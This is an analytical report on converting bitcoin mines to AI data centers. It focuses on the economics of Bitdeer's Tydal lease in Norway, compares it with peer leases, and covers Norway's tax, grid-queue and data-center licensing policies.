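When an investor has rights over a mine's power, the mining company may have to pay before it can use that power for AI. Soluna, a smaller American company, wanted to move electricity from two Texas mines to planned AI buildings, and on December 3 it bought the right to do so from its partner, Spring Lane Capital. According to Basis Desk, the price was $10 million in cash and stakes of 8 to 9.5 percent in the AI projects.

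### What a megawatt-hour earns

Bitdeer's second-quarter accounts allow a rough comparison between mining and the Volta lease. At the company's average price of $44 per megawatt-hour (MWh), $84.7 million buys about 1.93 million MWh of electricity for its own rigs. The mining column below divides each item by those megawatt-hours. The lease columns divide the rent by the 1.17 million MWh that Volta's halls could draw in a year at full load.

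| Dollars per MWh | Bitdeer's own mining | Tydal lease, first year | Tydal lease, 16-year average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 87 | 200 | 251 |
| Electricity | −44 | Volta pays | Volta pays |
| Other running costs | −3 | −20 | −25 |
| Left before depreciation | 40 | 180 | 226 |
| Depreciation | −41 | −27 | −27 |
| Left after depreciation | −1 | 153 | 199 |

Depreciation in the mining column includes share-based pay. In the lease columns, it is the remaining construction cost of about $500 million spread over 16 years.

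Before depreciation, the lease should earn Bitdeer about $210 million from the leased halls in its first year, compared with $47 million from mining, or four and a half times as much per MWh. The extra $163 million a year would repay a $500 million conversion in about three years, before interest and tax. If the conversion costs $810 million, the high estimate based on Bryhni's remarks, repayment would take about five years.

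The mining figures are averages across all the company's sites, which range from Texas to Bhutan, and the $44 also covers power for customers' rigs, so Tydal's mine may have done better or worse. The rent doesn't depend on how much power Volta uses. At 80 percent load it would come to $250 per MWh in the first year, but Bitdeer would earn no more.

Mining revenue can also change quickly. If the number of rigs worldwide stayed the same, bitcoin would have to reach about $187,000 for mining to earn as much before depreciation as the lease does in its first year. At bitcoin's December 3 price, mining would leave about $21 per MWh before depreciation, half the second-quarter figure.

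The comparison would be closer with the newest rigs. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) estimated in September that Bitmain's latest water-cooled model brought in $179 per MWh, compared with $113 for an older one. The median for AI colocation was between $175 and $180. But a miner pays for electricity out of that revenue, while in AI colocation the tenant often pays for it.

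Most of the landlords TheEnergyMag studied earned between $140 and $200 per MWh. Tydal's first-year rent is at the top of that range, and its 16-year average is well above it. The comparison is approximate because TheEnergyMag had to estimate how much capacity was in use during the quarter.

An AI cloud brings in much more per MWh because its customers also pay to use the GPUs. Bitdeer's AI cloud earned about $1,213 per MWh, the most of any company in the comparison, but still ran at a loss. CoreWeave, a large American AI cloud company, was paying about $322 per MWh for hosting, which covers services as well as rent.

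### From the first leases to December 2026

Core Scientific signed the first large lease in June 2024, two months after the halving. It had left bankruptcy that January. The tenant, CoreWeave, which had started out mining Ethereum, agreed to take 200 MW for 12 years and later increased this to about 590 MW.

The next group of deals came in the second half of 2025, and large technology companies backed several of them. TeraWulf leased space at its Lake Mariner site in New York State to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company that was too small to reassure lenders. Google guaranteed part of the rent and received warrants, which are rights to buy TeraWulf shares at a set price. In November, Cipher leased 300 MW to Amazon, and IREN sold Microsoft five years of AI cloud service for $9.7 billion. Hut 8 signed a lease with Fluidstack in December, also with Google's backing.

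Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (April 2026) reported that mining companies were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year. It attributed the shift to falling cryptocurrency prices and rising energy costs. Progress has varied by company. Ehsan's *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reported that colocation brought in 92 percent of Core Scientific's third-quarter revenue, up from 18 percent a year earlier. TeraWulf was at 71 percent in the second quarter. At Bitdeer, AI brought in only 6 percent of third-quarter revenue, and the company was still expanding its mining.

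The table compares Tydal with five of the largest leases. It leaves out IREN's contract, because Microsoft's payments also cover the GPUs.

| Landlord and tenant | Capacity (MW) | Years | Average yearly revenue per MW | Credit behind the rent | Shares or warrants given up | Delivery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer and Volta, Tydal | 121 IT | 16 | $2.4 million | Banks, $1.3 billion expected | None | First half due December 31, 2026 |
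| Core Scientific and CoreWeave | 590 billable | 12 | $1.4 million | CoreWeave | None reported | 485 MW earning rent |
| Core Scientific and AMD | 530 leased | 15 | $1.8 million | AMD | Unclear | From 2027 |
| TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 360 IT | 10 | $1.9 million | Google, $3.2 billion | Warrants for about 14 percent | Site partly earning rent |
| Cipher and Amazon | 300 gross | 15 | $1.2 million | Amazon | None reported | No AI revenue by June 2026 |
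| Hut 8 and an AI developer | 200 gross | 18 | $2.0 million | Unclear | No new shares expected | Due second quarter of 2027 |

Tydal has the highest revenue per megawatt in the table, but part of the difference comes from how the companies count. Cipher and Hut 8 give gross capacity, which lowers their figures. A longer lease with yearly rent increases also has a higher average annual rent. In its first year, Tydal will bring in about $1.9 million per megawatt of IT capacity.

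Hut 8's lease is the closest match, because it dates from the same year and its rent also rises by 3 percent annually. Under this triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, while Bitdeer pays such costs out of what it receives from Volta, so the fairest comparison is income after these costs. Based on the terms in secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), an automatic summary of the company's filing, Hut 8 should earn about $1.54 million per gross megawatt in the first year, and Bitdeer about $1.58 million at Tydal. On this measure, Bitdeer got roughly the going rate for a site with power.

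CoreWeave pays Core Scientific a low rent because they made the deal in 2024, when AI companies had more sites to choose from, and because CoreWeave agreed to pay for much of the construction. AMD will pay about a fifth more per megawatt than CoreWeave does.

Amazon's strong credit is another likely reason for its low rent, because a landlord with such a tenant can borrow cheaply and accept less. Volta is a new company with little credit of its own, so some of what it pays probably compensates Bitdeer for that risk.

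Google's $3.2 billion protects TeraWulf for almost five years at Fluidstack's average rent, and the expected bank letters would protect Bitdeer for about as long. Bitdeer gave up no shares or warrants to get its deal, though it sold new shares to pay for construction. But Google had already committed when TeraWulf announced its lease, while Bitdeer was still waiting for the banks.

### How much is running

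Core Scientific has the longest delivery record. In late 2025 it planned to have 250 MW billable by year-end, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Its results for the first quarter of 2026 still showed only 243 MW. Billable capacity reached 437 MW by mid-July and 485 MW by November.

Core Scientific missed its target by at least several months and then caught up quickly, and its tenant, CoreWeave, did not leave because of the delay. About another 100 MW was in testing in November, and the last part of the CoreWeave contract is due by early 2027. A delay of a few months at Tydal would be in line with this record.

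A site can have power long before its owner collects rent. In March 2026, Core Scientific said it had energized about 350 MW for CoreWeave, but its next quarterly results showed it was billing for over 100 MW less. The unbilled capacity still had to be tested and handed over.

It is unclear how much of the industry's announced capacity is in service, but two companies give a rough idea. Core Scientific has leased about 1,120 MW to CoreWeave and AMD, of which 485 MW is earning rent, and Hut 8 has about 1,530 MW under contract. If none of Hut 8's capacity were running, 18 percent of the combined 2,650 MW would be earning rent. The two companies define capacity slightly differently, and capacity leased in 2026 could hardly be running yet.

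Judging by their revenue, the other miners also seem to be at an early stage. TeraWulf's AI leases brought in $31.9 million in the second quarter of 2026. At $1.9 million per megawatt a year, that is the rent on about 67 MW of fully rented capacity. Cipher had no AI revenue that quarter, but Amazon's rent was not due to begin until August.

Keel Infrastructure is in a harder position. It finished shutting down all its American mines in the second quarter to make room for data centers, and had no AI revenue to replace the lost bitcoin. Its Canadian mines are still running. Bitdeer took a similar risk at Tydal, but with a much smaller part of its business.

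Legal disputes can also delay a project. In October 2025, Bitdeer's main AI project was at Clarington, Ohio. A neighboring company has since gone to court, and by the end of July 2026 Bitdeer no longer gave a completion date.

### Debt and a handful of tenants

AI hosting companies have to pay for construction before they collect rent. Six companies that already had regular AI hosting revenue spent nearly 15 times that revenue on investment in a single quarter, according to TheEnergyMag. That spending includes their other businesses, and much of it is for buildings that will earn rent later. Even so, the companies depend heavily on money from lenders or new shareholders.

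Core Scientific had about $4.3 billion of long-term debt in November, more than its stock market value of $3.8 billion. The debt is about eight times its annualized third-quarter operating earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Those earnings should rise as AMD moves in, but if a building is late, the company would have to keep paying interest while it waits for the income. Ehsan pointed out that such delays would hurt shareholders first. The company's shares fell by more than 10 percent on each of two days around its results, despite the growth in rent.

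CoreWeave was renting every megawatt that Core Scientific billed for, and it needs a lot of outside money. Its interest bill was $846 million in the third quarter, or 23 percent of revenue, and its customers advanced it $2.1 billion. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) described these customers as an increasingly important source of funding. If they paid less in advance, CoreWeave would have to borrow more, and its landlords would have reason to worry.

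That is still a better position than Volta's in one respect, since CoreWeave has a large business and many other sites.

Several landlords with different tenants may also depend on the same AI laboratory. TheEnergyMag has linked Anthropic to Riot Platforms, another mining company, and to a Hut 8 data center in Texas through the cloud company Lambda. If Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, Volta, Riot and Lambda could come under pressure in the same year. Bitdeer would then be looking for a replacement tenant at Tydal while other landlords were looking for replacements too.

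Customers can also withdraw from sites that are late. *Microsoft Drops Nscale AI Data Center After UK Power Delays* (Jones, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's planned data center in England in October 2026, after delays pushed reliable grid power into the 2030s. Jones treated this as a warning to bitcoin miners. The English project was a new site waiting for power, a problem converted mines avoid, so the warning applies better to miners who announce large expansions on grid connections they don't yet have.

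### Mines that stay mines

Many bitcoin mines are poor candidates for AI. Bitdeer's list of sites gives a rough idea of how many. At the end of July 2026, the company had 1,752 MW online and planned to keep 824 MW of it, or 47 percent, for bitcoin alone, including its mines in Bhutan and Ethiopia and one in Ohio. It was still evaluating another 647 MW at Rockdale and Molde. Only 281 MW, most of it at Tydal, was already running AI computers or being converted.

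Bitdeer does not give its reasons for each site, but Bhutan's low river flows in winter or a lack of fiber at a remote mine could deter an AI tenant. Some countries also have trouble importing advanced GPUs.

Investors have nevertheless begun buying mining companies for their sites. In June 2026 the data center developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a large stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*). AiOnX plans to convert Genesis's mines to AI, but it will have to find out which ones are suitable.

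### Where the mining went

When a mine closes, bitcoin keeps working. The network makes fewer guesses, so the software makes a correct guess easier to find, and the remaining miners share the same number of new coins as before.

The Bitcoin network's computing power fell by 10.6 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, from 1,071 to 957 quintillion guesses a second. TheEnergyMag estimated in August that listed mining companies' computing power fell faster, by 13.4 percent. Together they lost 49 quintillion guesses a second, or 43 percent of the network's decline. AI conversions probably explain less than that, because some companies were switching off unprofitable rigs. Cango, for example, shut down inefficient machines and moved capacity to places with cheaper power.

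Some of the displaced mining moved to other companies. Bitdeer's mining grew by 44 percent over the same period, while the rest of the listed group's shrank by 21 percent. It kept growing while Tydal was under construction, from 73 quintillion guesses a second at its own sites in June to 82 quintillion in September. At Bitdeer's average efficiency, Tydal's 180 MW could have run rigs making about 11 quintillion guesses a second, or 1.2 percent of the network's total. Bitdeer more than replaced that capacity elsewhere. It also places rigs in other companies' data centers, so it can keep mining without using its own grid connections.

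The rigs leaving Hut 8's halls will probably run again too. American Bitcoin (2026) said it would keep its mining fleet. The machines it has to move make 14.9 quintillion guesses a second, more than half of its whole fleet's capacity in March. Many of its rigs are fairly new. It had pledged 3,090 bitcoins to Bitmain to buy nearly two-thirds of that fleet, according to TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026). Leaving them in storage would be expensive, but AI companies are also looking for sites with 200 MW of spare power.

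Each closure makes mining slightly more profitable for the miners who remain. The network's decline in the first half of 2026 raised the number of bitcoins a rig could earn by about 12 percent. A miner in Molde or Bhutan benefits from that without spending anything, and if enough others leave, the case for converting the remaining mines weakens. So far, bitcoin's falling price has mattered more. It dropped about 22 percent between the third quarter and December 3.

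## Norway's rules and disputes over power for mining and AI

Norway has not banned bitcoin mining, although its parliament, Stortinget, has asked the government three times since 2024 to study or propose restrictions. The bans the government has planned cover only new mines, so they would not have closed the one at Tydal. On November 9, 2026, the government announced that it aimed to introduce a licensing system for data centers of every kind, and it wants existing centers to need a license too. That system could affect the converted site more than the planned bans.

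### Taxes and registration

Norway has charged ordinary data centers a reduced electricity tax since 2016. In its 2023 budget, the government moved to end the reduced rate for mining. The difference was then worth about $15 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Bitdeer's mining earned about $40 per MWh before depreciation in the second quarter of 2026, so a tax difference of that size would give a miner a real reason to convert. The rates have changed since, and it is unclear what Tydal would save today.

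Sweden taxed bitcoin mining and other computing alike. It gave data centers a reduced energy tax in 2017 and withdrew it from all of them in July 2023, so converting a Swedish mining site to AI does not lower the tax. The full rate was then nearly $40 per MWh, before a discount in the north. That would have taken most of what a miner like Bitdeer earns, but HIVE hopes to get rent of about $160 per MWh at Boden. A tax applied equally to both therefore still favors AI, whose operators can afford to pay it.

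Value-added tax (VAT) has been another problem for Swedish miners, including HIVE. A company can normally reclaim VAT on its equipment only if it makes taxable sales, and a miner, unlike a landlord with a tenant, has no identifiable customer to invoice.

Norway also began requiring data centers to register, under rules that took effect on January 1, 2025. Data Center Dynamics' *Norway plans law to close the door on cryptomining data centers* described the aims as discouraging mining and helping municipalities decide which projects to approve. Operators must report their services and how much power they subscribe to. Centers above 500 kilowatts had until July 1, 2025, to register, according to the Norwegian Government's *The data centre industry*.

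Registration has made mining easier to count. In January 2026 the register held 88 data centers, 8 of which used between 30 and 100 percent of their power for mining, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a committee report. Kristiansen (2026) reported in *Krypto-krasj på Stortinget* that nine operators were mining in 13 centers by August. The second count may include centers that mine only a little, so the two counts don't prove that five new mines opened, but they suggest that registration had not driven miners away.

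### The mining ban that has not arrived

In 2024 every party on the energy committee except the Liberals wanted limits on mining, because it used a lot of power and created little value in Norway (Stortinget). Parliament asked the government to study a ban and report back by the time it presented the 2025 budget, but the government missed that deadline.

In June 2025 Karianne Tung, then minister for digitalization, announced a temporary ban on new data centers that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-intensive technology. *Norway plans temporary ban on power intensive cryptocurrency mining* (Rasmussen, 2025) reported that the ban could take effect that autumn. In December, however, Tung told parliament that the government was still working on it and expected to have it ready early in 2026. Her letter, *Dokument 8:60 S (2025–2026) om konsesjonssystem for etablering av datasentre* (Digitaliserings-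 og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2025), described a national planning provision, a tool that lets the government restrict what municipalities may allow on their land. The provision would apply only to new, power-intensive mines.

By then the parties behind the 2026 budget had also asked for a proposal "as soon as possible" (translated from Norwegian). On March 12, 2026, parliament went further and asked for a proposal to ban new mining data centers, according to the law firm Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*. The resolution instructs the government but does not itself prohibit anything. In August, Kristiansen (2026) reported in *Krypto-forbud står i stampe* that the number of mining centers was growing and there was still no ban.

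Viseth (2026) wrote in the November 9 commentary *Dette lukter det søksmål av* that the government had tried and failed for several years to keep mining out. Licensing is now the government's most likely way to do so.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on an existing mine |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | In force since January 2025 | Must register, may keep mining |
| Temporary ban on new mines | Announced June 2025, not in force | None |
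| Ban on establishing mining centers | Requested by parliament in March 2026, not in force | Probably none |
| Pause in grid reservations | In force until August 1, 2027, at the latest | None unless it needs new capacity or approvals |
| Licensing of data centers | Planned | Probably needs a license |

The planned bans give owners of existing mines little reason to convert, since they could keep mining. A miner might still worry that a ban on new mines would lead to a ban on existing ones, which would be a reason not to buy new rigs for a Norwegian site. But the Volta lease should earn Bitdeer four and a half times as much per MWh as mining did, which is enough on its own to explain the conversion at Tydal.

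If the licensing system covers existing data centers and excludes mining, Bitdeer will have to convert or close its other Norwegian site, near Molde.

### How Norway hands out grid capacity

Norwegian grid companies must connect everyone who asks. If the existing grid cannot safely carry a new customer, the company must plan the necessary lines, apply for licenses and build the lines without undue delay. In the meantime, it reserves any available capacity for mature projects, which are those that can show they are likely to be built. Mature projects that don't get capacity join a queue, and a project that stops making progress can lose its place.

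The maturity criteria do not include what the power will be used for. Members of the Socialist Left, Centre and Red parties complained in the committee report that data centers often do well under this system because their plans are far along. The energy minister, Terje Aasland, had already defended the criteria in a comment included in Tung's letter, writing that companies can build data centers quickly but cannot overtake mature projects ahead of them in the queue.

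The amount of power they want has grown fast. *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026) gives the figures for November 2026, and the two ministers' answers to parliament give the earlier ones.

| Data centers' grid capacity (MW) | May 2025 | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reserved | 2,362 | 3,363 | 4,200 |
| In the queue | 4,210 | 4,465 | 9,100 |

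Operating data centers had only 800 MW connected in November, and Tydal's 180 MW equals almost a quarter of that. Norway's peak demand is a little over 25,000 MW. If developers built all the capacity they had reserved and used 80 percent of it on average, they would need about 29 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, almost twice Norway's surplus in a normal year.

The applicants will not build everything they have applied for. Tung noted in the letter that some companies seemed to be applying in several places at once. NVE, the energy directorate, expected data centers to use about 6 TWh in 2030, up from 2.1 TWh in 2024. That forecast already looks low, since the 800 MW connected in November would use 5.6 TWh a year at 80 percent load.

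### From refusal to licensing

In December 2025 Tung opposed the Socialist Left Party's proposal for a national licensing system. The party wanted data centers to show that they were useful to society, disclose their owners and customers, and use their waste heat.

Tung's main objection was that licensing would create unnecessary uncertainty about the rules, which could make Norway less attractive for data centers. Tung also objected that social usefulness, one of the proposed criteria, has no legal definition, changes over time and varies by sector, so officials would struggle to rank projects consistently. Revealing a data center's customers could make it a target for espionage or sabotage, and restricting new centers might breach Norway's agreement with the EU on free trade in goods and services. Tung wrote that if Norway was short of grid capacity or power, it should solve that through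 energy policy rather than by shutting one group of customers out of the market.

The minister was still saying no in late August 2026, when Teknisk Ukeblad's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026) compared the countries' rules. By the end of September the government was preparing a white paper on stricter rules, and the Socialist Left wanted a complete halt until those rules were in place (Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil stramme inn regler for datasentre* (2026)). The party later modeled its proposed halt on a five-year halt to building shopping centers that Norway introduced in 1999 (Digi.no's *Nytt datasenterforslag* (2026)).

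On November 9, eleven weeks after the August refusal, the government reversed its position and announced that it aimed to license data centers (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026). According to Viseth, the government also wants to abolish the duty to connect everyone, reserve more capacity for homes, hospitals and small businesses, and treat new data centers differently from expansions of existing industry. Viseth read that last point partly as a gesture to the trade unions.

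The same day, Statnett paused capacity reservations for data centers until August 1, 2027, at the latest. The pause also covers new applications for approval of how an installation will function on the grid, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). A converted bitcoin mine may need this approval for new equipment, even if its connection is years old. This could be why the pause nearly applied to Tydal, which has had power since 2022. Sævold reported that data centers with a connection date before August had to wait or could proceed depending on how far their construction had progressed.

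The data center industry objected. Reynir Johannesson, head of the trade association Norsk Datasenterindustri, pointed out that Poland had cut its queue by 90 percent in a few months by making applicants put up money. He called it unfortunate that Norway had gone straight to a licensing system that would take years to introduce, according to Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026). Abelia, a business association for technology companies, was particularly critical of retroactive rules.

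Some groups outside the industry also opposed licensing. The environmental foundation ZERO had told parliament that licensing would add bureaucracy and discriminate between grid customers. The Progress Party wanted Norway to build more power plants instead. Lars Haltbrekken of the Socialist Left welcomed the plan but wanted all new data centers to wait until it was in place (Nejad (2026), in *Åpner for inngrep i eksisterende datasentre*).

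### Would Tydal count as useful?

The new digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, has said that data centers that run public services, health records and the tax system are useful, and that those that mine cryptocurrency are not. He has not classified the data centers in between, and admitted that it was hard to say where to draw the line. The government plans to decide in the autumn of 2027.

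Haakon Bryhni, who chairs Tydal Data Center, expects the American AI company to have many customers in Norway, but nobody has said how much of the computing they will use. The Tydal site would do badly on some criteria that political parties have proposed. The Socialist Left, the Greens and the Red Party want the authorities to know who the customers are, but Bryhni told Digi.no that the contract did not allow him to name the customer. The Greens also want Norwegian or European owners, but Bitdeer is based in Singapore, and so is Volta, according to its website.

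On waste heat, Tydal would do better than many sites, since the company has already laid pipes to a neighboring plot.

The leased halls should be running long before the government defines which data centers need a license, and it has promised generous transitional arrangements. It also has reason to be careful, because the state lost a Supreme Court case in 2010 over a retroactive change to the shipping tax. Viseth expects lawsuits if licensing covers existing centers. The two unleased halls face more risk from the new rules. Bitdeer plans to have them ready in the second half of 2027, when the definition is due, and any tenant will want to know whether they need a license.

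### Should a miner's connection pass to an AI tenant?

Before licensing Tydal's expansion, the authorities checked whether the grid could carry the load and whether the equipment would harm its surroundings. The application did not mention mining, and the authorities did not judge whether mining was a good use of 180 MW, so there is no earlier judgment of social value to apply to the AI tenant.

Under the principle of neutrality in Norwegian energy law, the owner has a right to the grid connection and may use it for any lawful business, just as a factory may change its products without rejoining the grid queue. Tydal Data Center also agreed to pay the full cost of its connection, and Bitdeer has spent heavily on the assumption that it could keep the power. Taking the power away would hurt Norway's reputation with investors, which is what Abelia fears from retroactive rules.

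There is also a practical argument for letting miners keep their capacity when they convert to AI. If they had to give it up and reapply, most would continue mining, which nearly all of Norway's political parties want to limit, and the country would get no power back. At the bitcoin price of early December, an average Bitdeer mine still covered its running costs, so the company could probably have kept mining at Tydal.

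That argument depends on mining remaining legal and profitable, though. If Norway banned existing mines, or if the price of bitcoin fell far enough, the mines' capacity would become available to others. A 16-year AI lease ties up that capacity for much longer than a mine with three-year rigs might have. Bitdeer also gains a lot from a right that the grid company allocated by maturity and place in the queue, while a battery plant or hospital that needs the power gets no chance to argue for it.

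AI tenants are much less willing than miners to have their power cut, and Statnett is to draw up conditions to stop large AI data centers from disturbing the power system with sudden swings in demand, according to Viseth. Tydal's planned battery may address both problems, but other converted mining sites may not have one.

A new technical assessment is therefore easy to justify whenever a mine converts, even if the total load stays the same, and it could be quick because the lines and transformers are already in place. A new assessment of social value is harder to defend at a site like Tydal, where the owner signed a lease and rebuilt the halls under the old rules. It would be fairer at Molde, which has no tenant or contractor, as long as Bitdeer knew the criteria before it began spending money.

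### Jobs and taxes in Tydal

Tydal municipality sees only advantages in the project, according to Evertiq, which cited the Swedish broadcaster SVT. The municipality expects more than 100 permanent jobs, plus work in related services. Jens Arne Kvello, a local Centre Party leader, said that a rural municipality usually has to offer support to attract a business, "but here it's the other way around" (translated from Swedish). The Centre Party is more cautious nationally. Its member on the energy committee backed the ban on new mines and wanted the government to study licensing.

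The company forecasts about 100 jobs, including its customers' specialists, which is slightly fewer than the municipality forecasts. About half of those jobs already existed in August, so the conversion would add around 50. Some of the specialists may not live in Tydal.

One hundred jobs is a lot for a municipality of 770 people, but very few for the amount of electricity the campus would use. At 80 percent load, the whole campus would use about 1.26 TWh a year, or one TWh for about every 80 jobs. Members of Norsk Datasenterindustri had 730 full-time positions in September 2024, according to Tung's letter, and all Norwegian data centers together used 2.1 TWh that year. That is nearly 350 jobs per TWh, about four times Tydal's figure. The comparison is rough because the 730 positions include office staff and not every data center belongs to the association.

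Construction employs more people for a shorter time. According to an analysis by the consultancy Menon Economics, cited in the letter, building Green Mountain's data center near Stavanger took about 980 person-years of work, and about half the workers were local. Several hundred people were on site at Tydal in November, but Tydal is too small to supply half of them, so many of the wages will be spent elsewhere.

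Norwegians pay municipal income tax where they are registered as residents, so the municipality also collects more tax if the permanent staff live there. The 15 houses the company is having built may therefore be worth more to the municipality than 15 jobs for commuters.

It is unclear how much property tax the data center will pay. Norwegian municipalities may tax business property at up to 0.7 percent of its taxable value each year. Production equipment is generally exempt, so Volta's expensive computers probably won't be taxed. Every billion kroner of taxable land and buildings would bring in at most 7 million kroner a year, or about 9,000 kroner per resident.

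### Noise, land, water and power bills

The conversion takes little new land, because it stays largely within the old industrial site. Noise could fall, because larger coolers can run their fans more slowly, or rise, because any backup generators would need regular testing. The effect on the lake is unknown, since Bitdeer has not said how much cooling water it will draw.

Kvello speaks for the municipality, and residents' views may differ. Kristiansen described growing national opposition to data centers, especially those that mine cryptocurrency.

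Converting the Tydal mine to an AI data center should hardly change the wholesale electricity price, because the data center will use about as much power as the mine did at full capacity. If the mine had closed and nothing had replaced it, central Norway's power surplus, which holds down prices there, would have been up to 1.26 TWh a year larger. That would have benefited customers throughout the price area, not just in Tydal.

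Grid charges, however, can rise when a mine closes. When a bitcoin mine at Hadsel in northern Norway closed in 2024 after complaints about noise, the local grid company warned that a typical household would pay 2,500 to 3,000 kroner more a year. The mine had been covering a large share of the grid's fixed costs. Tensio has many more customers than the company at Hadsel, so losing Tydal would cost each of them less.

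According to Viseth, NVE has warned that connecting more and more data centers could sharply raise both grid charges and power prices. Hadsel was different because its grid was already built, while many of the data centers in the queue need new lines. On grid charges, Tydal is more like Hadsel. Tensio's other customers are probably better off with a large customer using the existing equipment than with none, as long as the AI data center doesn't require expensive new reinforcements.
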